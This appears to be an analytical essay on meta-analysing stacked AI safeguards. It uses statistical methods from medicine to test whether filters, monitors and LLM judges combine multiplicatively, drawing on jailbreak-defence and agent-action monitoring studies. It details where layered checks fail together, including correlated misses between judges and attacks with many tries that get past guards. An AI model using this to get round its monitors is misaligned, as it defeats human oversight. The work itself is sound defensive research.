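
In the three-study example there are four bundles and the rank is two, which leaves one degree of freedom. The standard model fits exactly, so Q = 0. The additive model misses each of the two monitor results by 0.3. If every contrast has a standard error of 0.2,

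$$Q_a=\frac{0.3^2+0.3^2}{0.2^2}=4.5,\qquad p\approx0.03,$$

and the analyst rejects additivity. With standard errors of 0.3, the same calculation gives 2.0 and p ≈ 0.16, and the analyst keeps it. The bias is identical in both cases.

Those figures also assume that every study's estimate exactly equals its true value. This interaction nearly doubles the number of successful attacks, but when results vary by chance, the test detects it 56% of the time with standard errors of 0.2 and 29% of the time with standard errors of 0.3. To detect it 80% of the time, each standard error would have to be about 0.15.

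Sometimes there is no overall test of additivity. The two-study version is connected, but it has three bundles and a rank of two, so no degrees of freedom remain. A disconnected network has no overall test either, because there is no standard analysis to compare with. An analyst could still test additivity within a piece that contains A, B, A+B and an undefended arm, but that would not test the sums that join one piece to another.

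### Differences between studies can imitate an interaction, or hide one

A significant result does not prove that the safeguards interact. In the example, the −0.6 and the −1.2 come from different papers. Perhaps the monitor works just as well behind a filter, but the paper that tested it there used harder attacks. With one study per comparison, the data fit both explanations equally well.

The test compares the misfit with sampling error alone, so real differences between studies cause false alarms. In the simulations by Petropoulou and colleagues, effects that truly added failed the test 3.5% of the time when the studies shared the same true effects. With a between-study variance τ² of 0.10, they failed it 18.8% of the time. (A τ² of 0.10 means that a typical study's odds ratio differs from the average by a factor of about 1.4.)

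This problem could be worse for AI safeguards, because researchers can easily run thousands of attack prompts. Larger samples reduce sampling error but not the differences between papers. In the three-study example with τ² at 0.10, the test would reject truly additive effects 29% of the time with standard errors of 0.2, and 55% of the time with standard errors of 0.1. When papers have large samples and differ from one another, a rejection is therefore weak evidence of an interaction.

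Random effects lead to the opposite error. A random-effects model estimates τ² from the excess misfit, whatever its source. In the example with standard errors of 0.2, *Q*ₐ is 4.5 and we would expect about 1 by chance, so the excess of 3.5 gives a τ² of 0.14. Adding this τ² to every study's variance reduces the misfit to 1.0, the value expected by chance. The estimate for B stays at −0.9, but its 95% interval widens from [−1.18, −0.62] to [−1.49, −0.31].

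The wider interval is better in one way, because it includes both of the monitor's true effects (−1.2 alone and −0.6 behind the filter), which the narrow one excludes. But a reader would conclude that the monitor's effect varies unpredictably between studies, when it depends entirely on whether there is a filter. The additivity test does not use τ², so an analyst who runs it still gets 4.5. An analyst who fits only the random-effects additive model gets an estimate and heterogeneity that both look ordinary.

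One check for this is to compare τ² in the two models, since a much larger value in the additive model suggests that its τ² includes variation caused by interactions. The review protocol *Psychosocial interventions for military personnel with PTSD* specifies that comparison and a more direct check, which is whether component A has the same effect in trials of A against C as in trials of A+B against B+C. For a filter, the direct check would compare papers that added it to a bare model with papers that added it to a model with a monitor.

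### Adding interaction terms

If the effects do not add, the analyst can give the interaction its own column in matrix C, with a 1 for every bundle that contains both components. With the bundles in the order no safeguards, A, B, A+B, and the columns in the order A, B, interaction, the example becomes

$$
C_{\text{int}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The rest of the calculation is unchanged. It now recovers −1.2, −1.2 and +0.6 exactly, but the estimates are less precise. The standard error for B rises from 0.14 to 0.20, and the interaction has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.15. On the ratio scale, the pair lets through between 1.05 and 3.2 times as many attacks as the product of the two separate ratios implies. This interval excludes 1, so we can reject additivity, but it is too wide to show whether the departure is large enough to matter.

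Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian models for aggregate and individual patient data component network meta‐analysis* that estimating an interaction between two components requires a network with studies that vary each component and studies with both in one arm, in a pattern that allows the effects to be separated. They warn that including too many interactions may make the components' own effects impossible to estimate. Ten safeguards have 45 possible pairwise interactions, not counting those among three or more.

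If no study includes a given pair of safeguards together, the column for their interaction is all zeros and the interaction has to be left out of the model. Rücker and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming the interaction is zero, and that the data cannot test this assumption. This is a problem for the method's main attraction, predicting the effects of untried bundles, because the prediction for an untested pair depends on an interaction for which there is no evidence.

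A model that includes every estimable interaction fits the data as closely as standard network meta-analysis does, but it loses most of the additive model's gain in precision. *Analysing complex interventions using component network meta-analysis* therefore treats a model with a few interactions as a compromise between the additive model and standard network meta-analysis, and recommends involving clinicians in choosing the interactions. For safeguards, the equivalent would be to ask engineers which components process the same text or were trained on the same examples.

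### Letting the data choose the interactions

Forward selection automates the choice. It begins with the additive model, tries each estimable interaction, and keeps the one that reduces Q the most. It then repeats the search and stops when no remaining interaction has a p-value below 0.157. That threshold comes from the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which accepts another parameter only if it lowers Q by more than 2. (The worked example with standard errors of 0.3 sits exactly on the line.)

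In an early version of their simulation paper, Petropoulou and colleagues apply these steps to the nausea data, with any adverse event as the outcome. The additive model had a Q of 103.5, compared with 44.8 for the standard model, a difference of 58.7 on nine degrees of freedom (p < 0.0001). Adding a single interaction, between ondansetron and scopolamine, reduced Q to 53.7. Nearly all the failure of additivity came from this one pair of drugs, an unusually clear result for this kind of analysis.

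The evidence for the next two interactions was much less convincing. The procedure added one between aprepitant and scopolamine (p = 0.06) and one between metoclopramide and tropisetron (p = 0.12), after a search through 175 models. In all 19 disconnected versions of this network described earlier, it selected the ondansetron–scopolamine interaction first, but in 16 of them it then selected different interactions from those it had chosen in the full network.

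Efthimiou and colleagues object that stepwise methods run many tests and can produce models that perform poorly. Their alternative is to include all plausible interactions and shrink them towards zero, with less shrinkage where the data support an effect. In stochastic search variable selection, each interaction γ has a prior distribution with two parts,

$$\gamma\mid I\;\sim\;(1-I)\,N(0,\eta^2)+I\,N(0,g^2\eta^2).$$

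The first part of the prior is a narrow spike around zero, for interactions too small to matter, and the second is a wide slab, for those that might be large. The indicator *I* is 0 or 1, and the fitting algorithm updates it over thousands of iterations. The share of iterations with *I* = 1 is the estimated probability that the interaction belongs in the model. Analysts can also put expert opinion into the prior, for example an 80% chance for a pair they expect to interact. A second method, the Bayesian LASSO, replaces the two-part prior with a single sharply peaked one, but makes it harder to include such opinions.

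Neither method made much difference in the examples. Efthimiou and colleagues analysed 60 trials of psychotherapy for panic disorder, and the spike-and-slab model reduced the between-study standard deviation only from 0.66 to 0.61. In the example on internet therapies for depression, the standard deviation fell from 1.31 to 1.23. They conclude that additivity may often be a good approximation in practice, though they want more evidence.

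Their results could also mean that the data contained little information about interactions. In the panic data, many interactions had estimates near zero and inclusion probabilities near 50%. The prior probability was 50%, so the data barely changed it for those pairs. The component estimates became less certain too. The interval for cognitive restructuring, in log odds, was −0.28 to 0.92 in the additive model and −1.68 to 1.30 in the LASSO model. When the prior pulls every interaction towards zero and the data are weak, the prior itself produces some of the agreement with the additive model.

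Some evidence from medicine suggests that drug effects often add. Thorlund and Mills cite a 2003 review of trials designed to study interactions, in which 16% had a clinically relevant interaction and 6% a statistically significant one. They also compare direct and additive estimates for drugs against chronic lung disease and judge the match good, though two of the eight comparisons fit badly. Both involved adding a long-acting bronchodilator to a muscarinic agent. On its own, the bronchodilator cut the rate of flare-ups to 0.87 of the placebo rate (95% interval 0.79 to 0.96), but when it was added to the muscarinic agent the ratio was 1.07 (0.94 to 1.22). When an inhaled corticosteroid was added as well, the ratio was 0.91 (0.75 to 1.11), while the additive estimate was 0.70 (0.61 to 0.81).

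One reason to expect additive effects from drug combinations is that doctors usually combine drugs that act on different biological pathways. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to a filter and a monitor that both classify the same text.

### Two readings of the depression trials

In the network of depression treatments described earlier, only three of the 22 treatments were combinations, each of a talking therapy with an SSRI. The additive model raised Q from 102.45 to 109.12, a difference of 6.67 on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.083). Rücker and colleagues concluded from this nonsignificant result that additivity seemed justified.

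That is a defensible reading of a borderline result, but others are possible. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter, so the standard model's three extra effects would add 6. Since 6.67 is slightly more than 6, the standard model would have a marginally better AIC.

The estimates moved most for two combinations, and the two changes need different interpretations. For cognitive behavioural therapy plus an SSRI, Rücker and colleagues regard the drop in the odds ratio from 30.86 to 3.91 as desirable, which seems right. The results of the 34-patient trial behind the higher figure were compatible with odds ratios from 2.95 to 109.66 against the SSRI alone. Hardly any treatment for depression multiplies the odds of recovery by 30, and the many trials of the therapy and the drug separately are a better guide than one tiny study.

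The rise for problem-solving therapy plus an SSRI, from 1.54 to a statistically significant 2.32, is more suspicious. The significance could easily be an artefact of assuming that the effects add, since the sum of two apparently helpful effects is more helpful than either alone, whether or not the treatments actually combine that way.

Rücker and colleagues checked this by adding an interaction for the problem-solving pair. The odds ratio went back down to 1.56, with an interval from 0.67 to 3.65. Q fell by only 1.12 (p = 0.29), so they judged the interaction unnecessary. But that p-value comes from essentially one trial, which is too little data to distinguish the two models. Only the model without the interaction shows the combination to be clearly better than placebo.

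Oddly, the data conflict more with the welcome change than with the suspicious one. The standard interval for the cognitive therapy pair starts at 4.94, which excludes the additive estimate of 3.91. The interval for the problem-solving pair runs from 0.66 to 3.59, which includes the additive estimate of 2.32. People prefer the first change almost entirely because of what they know about depression treatment, rather than because of the test. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge about how much protection a second safeguard could plausibly add.

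### How often the checks work

Nobody knows the true interactions in real trials, but Petropoulou and colleagues set them in their simulations. Each network of 28 trials compared placebo, four single treatments and three pairs. Each arm had 50 to 200 patients, and 10% of the placebo patients had the outcome. In some scenarios, all effects were additive. In others, one pair's odds ratio was 1.5 times (a mild violation of additivity) or 2.0 times (a strong violation) the product of its components' odds ratios. The team used three levels of between-study variance, up to 0.10, and ran each scenario 1,000 times.

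| True situation | Test rejects additivity, connected network | Selection finds the correct model, connected network | Selection finds the correct model, disconnected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 3.5–18.8% | 45.8–69.3% | 66.4–83.4% |
| Mild violation (1.5) | 25.7–42.0% | 34.6–45.0% | 12.0–15.2% |
| Strong violation (2.0) | 65.6–73.8% | 54.6–74.6% | 21.6–26.3% |

The test missed most of the mild violations and more than a quarter of the strong ones. Even the 42% overstates its power, because it comes from the scenarios with the most between-study variance, where the test also often rejected additivity when it was true. A factor of 1.5 matters for safeguards, because an interaction of that size in the harmful direction would let about 3% of attacks succeed against a bundle that the additive model had rated at 2%.

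The consequences for the estimates were milder than the detection rates suggest, at least in connected networks. When effects added, the additive model had slightly smaller average squared errors than the standard one. Under a mild violation of additivity, the two models did about equally well, so failing to notice the violation added little to the average error. Under a strong violation, the additive model was clearly worse.

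Coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value, was a stricter test. With 1,000 runs, chance alone could move it from 95% to anywhere between 93.6% and 96.4%. The additive model's coverage stayed within that range when effects added and fell well below it when additivity was strongly violated. When additivity failed, only the standard model's coverage stayed within the range in every case.

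The simulated interactions all made the combination's effect larger than the product of the separate effects, whereas safeguards that catch the same attacks would make it smaller. Thorlund and Mills simulated this second kind of interaction, called antagonism, and reached much the same conclusion about the trade-off between precision and bias. Neither model was clearly better when the interaction was mild, but when it was strong, the extra precision was not worth the bias.

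Selection mostly failed in disconnected networks. It chose the additive model in 58% to 70% of runs with a mild violation of additivity, and in 46% to 52% of runs with a strong one. Its high success rate when effects did add therefore reflects a tendency to choose the additive model whether or not it is correct. Including the selected interactions also made the estimates worse on average than leaving all interactions out, even when a strong interaction was present.

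## On what scale should the effects of stacked safeguards add?

The same attack success rates can show an interaction between two safeguards on one scale and not on another. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate this with lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone, and 4.50% with both. In percentage points, the separate increases of 0.56 and 0.84 add up to 1.40, but the two exposures together raised the risk by 4.39, so they look strongly synergistic. In ratios, asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 and smoking by 8.6. The product is about 53, but the risk with both was only 41 times the baseline, so the interaction on this scale is in the opposite direction.

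VanderWeele and Knol add that if both exposures affect the outcome and do not interact on the difference scale, they must interact on the ratio scale, and vice versa. A claim that a filter and a monitor interact therefore means little unless the researchers name the scale. The component model does not determine which scale to use, since Rücker and colleagues allow log risk ratios, log odds ratios and mean differences as inputs.

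### Checks in series

For filters and for monitors that block, the way the safeguards work suggests a scale. Suppose a share *p₀* of attacks succeeds against the undefended model. The filter misses a fraction *f* of those attacks and the monitor misses a fraction *m*. An attack on the protected model succeeds only if it would have beaten the undefended model and both checks miss it. If the monitor is no more likely to miss an attack that the filter has missed, the success rate is *p₀fm*, and

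$$\log\frac{p_0fm}{p_0}=\log f+\log m .$$

Each check's log risk ratio is the logarithm of its own miss rate, and the bundle's log risk ratio is their sum. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes this multiplication argument as the usual justification for stacking checks on the actions of AI agents. If a set of fixed rules misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a language-model judge misses 10.5%, independent errors would leave about 1.4% that both miss. (The prediction held for that pair but failed badly for two judges.)

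If the attack success rate is 0.80 without safeguards, a filter that misses half of the attacks that would succeed lowers it to 0.40, and a monitor that misses 40% of them lowers it to 0.32 when used alone. With both, the rate is 0.16 if they miss attacks independently. An analyst who has only the rates without safeguards and with each one alone could predict the rate with both on any of three scales.

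| Scale | Filter | Monitor | Sum | Predicted rate with both | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.88 | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Log odds ratio | −1.79 | −2.14 | −3.93 | 0.07 | +0.89 |
| Log risk ratio | −0.69 | −0.92 | −1.61 | 0.16 | 0 |

Adding the risk differences for the filter and the monitor predicts a negative attack success rate, which is impossible. The sum counts attacks that either safeguard could stop twice. The monitor stops 48 of every 100 attacks when used alone, but only 24 when used behind the filter, because the filter has already stopped the other 24.

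Adding the log odds ratios gives a predicted rate of 0.07, less than half the true rate. An analyst would conclude that the checks interfere with each other, although by construction they don't. More data would strengthen this wrong conclusion. With 500 separate attacks in each of the four arms, the apparent interaction would be 4.2 standard errors from zero, and a test would almost certainly reject additivity.

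Risk differences are still the right scale for many decisions. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both, but the doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Similarly, a developer deciding whether a monitor is worth its cost needs to know how many attacks it would stop. It is sensible to estimate the log risk ratio first and then apply it to the developer's own attack success rate.

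### The case for log odds

Medical analysts have good reasons for preferring odds ratios, which *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* calls the most popular measure for yes-or-no outcomes. Odds ratios are symmetrical, meaning that it makes no difference whether the analyst counts successful or failed attacks. The filter in the example divides the odds of a successful attack by six and multiplies the odds of a failed one by six. Risk ratios can give very different predictions depending on which outcome the analyst counts. The filter raises the share of failed attacks from 20% to 60%, a factor of 3, and the monitor raises it to 68%, a factor of 3.4. Multiplying the original 20% by both factors predicts that 204% of attacks will fail. Adding effects in log odds always keeps the predicted rate between 0% and 100%, whereas an analyst using risk ratios has to impose those limits separately.

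But the symmetry does not suit a check that can only block attacks, because it can turn a successful attack into a failed one but never the reverse, so the two outcomes are not interchangeable. The statistician Mindel Sheps raised the same issue in 1958, when she asked whether to count the living or the dead. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) supports her answer with a model in which each patient has "switches" that turn a treatment's effect on or off. Under certain assumptions about the switches, the risk ratio stays stable between settings if the treatment lowers risk, and the ratio of survival rates stays stable if it raises risk. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers in entomology, toxicology, psychology, philosophy, computer science and epidemiology have rediscovered these ideas.

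Keeping predictions between 0 and 1 doesn't make them accurate. The log odds prediction of 7% may even be more dangerous than the risk difference prediction of −8%, because nobody would notice that it was wrong.

The choice of scale matters much less when attacks rarely succeed. If the undefended rate in the example were 5%, the predicted rate for the pair would be 0.98% using log odds and 1.00% using log risk ratios. But safeguard researchers often choose attacks that work. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time against one undefended model and about 15% against another. A filter that stopped half of the successful attacks on each model would have an odds ratio of 0.21 on the first and 0.46 on the second. In a meta-analysis of odds ratios, this would appear to be a real difference between studies, even though the filter performed equally well.

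Log odds could still be a suitable scale for a safeguard that changes the model itself, if the safeguard reduces the odds of complying with each request by a constant factor. The argument from checks in series doesn't apply to such a safeguard.

### When the checks miss the same attacks

If two checks miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the same set of attacks, the share that both miss is

$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

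Here φ is the failure correlation. Each of the two checks has a list with a 1 for every attack it misses and a 0 for every attack it catches, and φ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. When φ is zero, only the product remains.

In the running example, the product is 0.20 and the square root is 0.245. A φ of 0.37 adds 0.09, so both checks miss 29% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The bundle's attack success rate is then 0.80 × 0.29, or 23%, compared with 16% if the two checks missed attacks independently. The monitor is still useful, because the filter alone would let through 40%.

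The bundle's log risk ratio is log *p₁₂* and the sum of the separate effects is log *p₁* + log *p₂*, so the interaction is

$$\log\frac{p_{12}}{p_1p_2}=\log\!\left(1+\varphi\sqrt{\frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{p_1p_2}}\right).$$

In the example, the interaction is log(0.29/0.20), or +0.37, which equals φ only by coincidence. The interaction depends on the miss rates as well as on φ, and the same φ raises the joint miss rate by a much larger factor when the checks are good than when they are mediocre. With φ at 0.37, two checks that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 4.3 times as many as multiplying their miss rates predicts. If each misses 1%, the factor is 38. A single interaction term for "filter and monitor", fitted to papers that tested weak and strong versions, would therefore average very different quantities.

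Yang converts the overlap into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent checks, each with a miss rate equal to the geometric mean of the individual rates, that would give the observed joint miss rate. For two checks, it is log *p₁₂* divided by log √(*p₁p₂*). The correlated filter and monitor count as 1.5 layers. If every attack that the monitor missed also got past the filter, they would count as 1.1, which is slightly above 1 because the monitor's miss rate is lower than the geometric mean of the two rates.

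The miss rates in the formula must be measured on attacks that would have beaten the undefended model, but papers usually report success over all attacks. Multiplying the reported rates of 0.40 and 0.32 gives 0.128, and comparing this with the true rate of 0.16 with both checks implies a φ of 0.14, even though the checks are independent. The spurious correlation comes from the 20% of attacks that fail even without the checks, which are counted as if both checks had caught them. Dividing every rate by the undefended rate of 0.80 removes it.

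The formula also holds only if both safeguards receive the same input. As *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out, a safeguard that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives, so separate tests on the original prompt may not predict how the pair will perform.

### Why separately built checks fail together

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with redundant software, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the system compares or combines the outputs. The engineers hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

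In a million random tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in about 126. In two tests, eight programs failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, against a threshold of 2.33.

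Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This second mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. If these had been their only failures, φ would have been just 0.40 despite that overlap. When two checks have very different miss rates, φ cannot get close to 1, so a moderate value may mean that the worse check catches nothing the better one misses.

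Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how such overlap could arise without any contact between the teams. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all programs that teams might write that would fail on input *x*. For any particular input, two programs chosen separately both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over inputs,

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

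The first term is the multiplication prediction, and the second is the variance in difficulty. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and the rest vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% you get by multiplying their individual failure rates.

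A filter and a monitor work differently, so attacks that are hard for one may not be as hard for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) covers this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance. Suppose half of the attacks in the running example are easy to catch, and the filter misses 20% of them and the monitor 10%. The other half are hard, and the filter misses 80% of them and the monitor 70%. The average miss rates are still 50% and 40%. Within each half the checks miss independently, so together they miss 2% of the easy attacks and 56% of the hard ones, or 29% overall, the same joint miss rate that the φ of 0.37 produced.

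Covariance can also be negative. If the monitor did well on the attacks that are hard for the filter and badly on the easy ones, the pair would miss only 11% of attacks, fewer than if their misses were independent. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application without measuring it.

The interaction therefore depends partly on the choice of attacks, which complicates a meta-analysis of safeguards. A paper that used only the hard half of the attacks would find miss rates of 80% and 70% for the two safeguards alone and 56% for both together. Because 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, it would report no interaction between the filter and the monitor. A paper that used both halves would report an interaction of +0.37 for the same two safeguards.

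Redundancy can still help. Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average system was ten times as reliable as the average program, but some combinations were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the theory beyond software, to redundant components whose chance of failure varies with the operating environment.

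### Zeros, impossible predictions and repeated attempts

When a bundle stops every attack, the usual correction adds half a success to each arm, which makes the log risk ratio depend on the number of attacks. If 80 of 100 attacks succeed against the undefended model and none succeed against the bundle, the corrected log risk ratio is −5.1. If 800 of 1,000 succeed against the undefended model and still none against the bundle, it is −7.4. The standard error is about 1.4 in both cases, so a study of such a bundle would have about a fiftieth of the weight of a study with a standard error of 0.2.

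For data this sparse, *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis* favours modelling the counts instead. *A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* recommends considering the arcsine difference for small or zero counts. This measure compares the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates. It is defined when a rate is zero, but it does not fit checks in series. In the running example, it would predict 3% for the pair instead of 16%. Sometimes only a bound is available. In one collection of 129 dangerous actions, Yang found none that both the rules and a judge missed, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of up to 2.8%.

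Predicted success rates above 100% usually arise when a safeguard makes attacks more successful or when the undefended rate is calculated from a defended one. If a paper with unusually strong attacks reports 30% success against the filter and monitor together, dividing by their pooled multipliers, 0.5 and 0.4, gives an undefended rate of 150%. The filter and monitor must have missed a larger share of these attacks than the pooled estimates suggest, and capping the prediction at 100% would hide that.

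For a harmful component, Sheps's rule gives a better answer because it compares the shares of attacks that fail. For example, a tool that rewrites prompts for clarity might accidentally turn 20% of failed attacks into successful ones. On a model where 40% of attacks succeed, the tool raises the success rate to 52%, a risk ratio of 1.3. Applying that ratio to a model where 80% succeed predicts a rate of 104%. The tool multiplies the share of failed attacks by 0.8 on both models, so the correct prediction is 84%.

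Repeated attempts also change the scale on which effects add. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if any of several tries works. Suppose each try succeeds 5% of the time against the undefended model, and the same filter and monitor together reduce this to 1%. With 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 92% without safeguards, 72% with the filter, 64% with the monitor and 39% with both. Adding the log risk ratios would predict 49% for the pair, so an analyst would report a synergy between checks that work independently on every try. The multiplication argument applies to single attempts and may not hold for papers that report only the result of a long search.

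### False refusals add up differently

Adding a check tends to reduce successful attacks but increase false refusals, because an attack has to get past every check, while any one check can block a harmless request. If errors are independent, a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests and a monitor that wrongly blocks 8% would together block 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6%. Ten checks that each block 2% would together block 18%. The checks' effects add on the logarithm of the share of harmless requests that get through, so an analyst should count those requests rather than the refusals.

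Overlap between safeguards helps the developer when they wrongly block harmless requests, because two checks that block mostly the same requests block few more in total than one does. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards separately on a set of harmless prompts, and 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one. The paper calculates that this figure would have been 81% if the refusals were independent. But the undefended model already refused 8% of the prompts, and the calculation includes those refusals in all seven rates. Counting them once gives about 68%, so the safeguards' refusals did overlap, but less than the 81% figure suggests.

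The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. Two of the seven safeguards did more than block or pass a request. One added a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and the other altered the request several times and took a vote. Neither formula for independent checks can predict refusals that arise from such changes.

### Choosing the scale before seeing the results

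An analyst who tries several scales and reports the one that fits best can make an interaction appear or disappear. In the running example, switching from log odds to log risk removes the interaction. That switch is correct there, but correlated checks that stop a few attacks on top of a high baseline could look additive on some other scale by coincidence. A p-value computed on the chosen scale would not account for the analyst having tried several.

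The usual precaution in medicine is to fix the measure in advance and then repeat the analysis with other measures. For checks in series, the results should differ between scales if the log risk model is right and baseline rates are high. The log odds analysis should then show antagonism, and the analyst can calculate how much before looking at the data.

The definition of a failure needs the same treatment. One judge in Yang's study asked for human review of 47 of 560 dangerous actions. Five conclusions reversed depending on whether those requests counted as catches or misses, and each time, counting them as catches favoured the judge that deferred most often. Yang reported every result both ways because the right choice depends on whether a person is there to do the review.

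## When filters and monitors are tested singly and together, do their effects add?

Four studies published between August and November 2026 tested safeguards both alone and in combination, which allows a direct test of the multiplication rule for stacked checks. The rule works well on average, but for particular pairs it can be wrong by a factor of four or more, with errors in both directions.

### Two guards reading the same answer

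*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* covers 19 attacks and 15 defences. Its tests of combined defences used five of the attacks, 100 harmful goals and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Attacks succeed against these models often enough to show differences between defences. Two of the defences, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, filter the model's answers.

Llama Guard alone cut attack success by 67.0%, WildGuard alone cut it by 70.8%, and the two together cut it by 83.7%. That left 16.3% of attacks getting through. If the two filters missed attacks independently, only 9.6% would have got through (33.0% × 29.2%), a cut of 90.4%. WildGuard therefore stops 71% of attacks on its own but only about 51% of those that Llama Guard misses.

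The apparent interaction could come from averaging. All these percentages are averages over ten combinations of attack and model, and averages need not multiply even when the rule holds exactly in every combination. Suppose successful attacks are split evenly between two kinds, and each of two guards stops every attack of the first kind and none of the second. Either guard alone halves average success, and so do both together, but multiplying the averages predicts a drop to a quarter. The prediction fails even though the guards don't interact within either kind of attack.

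The paper's results for each attack allow a fairer test. Multiplying within each of the ten combinations and then averaging predicts a cut of 83.6%, and the observed cut is 83.7%. With a third guard, GuardReasoner, multiplying the averages predicts a cut of 96.8%, multiplying before averaging predicts 87.4%, and the observed cut is 86.7%. An analyst who extracted only the averages would report a strong interaction that mostly comes from averaging.

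The close match for the pair of guards is partly luck, because errors for different attacks cancel out.

| Attack | Successes predicted by multiplying, out of 200 | Successes observed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2 | 7 |
| DSN | 6 | 18 |
| Refusal | 1 | 4 |
| SequentialBreak | 121 | 111 |
| ReNeLLM | 31 | 20 |

With the first three attacks, which both guards handle well, 29 attempts succeeded, where multiplication predicts about eight. A few goals may be hard for both guards, but grading errors could have the same effect. The model that graded the answers agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample from defended systems. If it labels a harmless answer as a jailbreak, that answer counts as a failure of both guards, even though they were right to let it through. Errors of a few per cent would be enough, and another result suggests that they occur. A pair of input guards let none of the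 Adaptive attacks through, but when the two output guards were added, three goals in every hundred succeeded on each model. Any guard in that stack could block a request, so the extra guards cannot have caused those successes.

The last two attacks succeeded less often than multiplication predicts, probably because repeated attempts can make independent checks look as if they strengthen each other. The attacker had up to 36 tries per goal with SequentialBreak and 80 with ReNeLLM. Against ReNeLLM on Vicuna, an input guard called Prompt Guard appeared useless on its own. The attack succeeded on 94 of 100 goals with it and 91 with no defense. But adding it to WildGuard, used here to check the input, reduced successes from 60 to 43. Only one try has to get through, so a guard can block many of 80 tries without preventing success on any goal. Its contribution becomes visible only once another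 guard has left few tries that succeed.

The paper also reports the average success rate of a single run, which only partly removes the problem because a run may still include several versions of an attack. On that measure, multiplying within each combination predicts a cut of 93.5% for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and the observed cut is 91.5%. About a third more attacks get through than predicted, a much smaller departure than in the headline averages.

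Averaging across attacks can also make safeguards appear synergistic. A perplexity filter, which blocks improbable-looking text, cut attack success by 19.2%, and Prompt Guard cut it by 54.0%. Multiplying the average success rates that remain predicts a 62.8% cut for the pair, but together they cut it by 69.6%. The perplexity filter stopped nearly all DSN attacks, most of which Prompt Guard missed, and did almost nothing against the others. Multiplying separately for each attack and then averaging predicts a 67.3% cut, which accounts for most of the difference between 62.8% and 69.6%.

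### Rules and judges reading the same action

Yang avoided both problems by giving every check the same cases and recording each verdict. The cases were actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a production database, and 560 of them should have been blocked. The checks were four language models acting as judges and a rule layer of 174 text patterns. No attacker adapted to the checks.

The rule layer and a judge based on Claude Opus, the pair from the earlier multiplication example, together missed 1.3% of the dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. The Opus judge and a second judge, based on Claude Haiku, each missed 10.5% alone. Together they missed 5.2%, where multiplication predicts 1.1%, because the Opus judge missed about half of the actions that the Haiku judge missed. As log risk ratios, the interactions are −0.1 for the rules with the Opus judge and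 +1.5 for the two judges.

The other pairs follow the same pattern. The median failure correlation was 0.002 for the four pairs that combined rules with a judge and 0.34 for the six pairs of judges. Choosing a second judge from a different company did not help much. A GPT-5.5 judge and a DeepSeek judge together were equivalent to 1.26 independent layers (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45) when requests for human review counted as misses.

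The pattern of overlap was more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the tests with fixed model versions, the Claude Sonnet judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 because the first test had used a different version of that model. The judges still overlapped heavily with one another and little with the rule layer.

Additivity also implies that improving one check proportionally improves every stack that contains it. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses. A stack of rules and judges should then have missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions. It missed the same number as before, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught. This was a single pack that newly caught fewer than 20 actions, so other improvements might help more. But the result is a reason to be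 wary of predicting a stack's performance from updated tests of one part.

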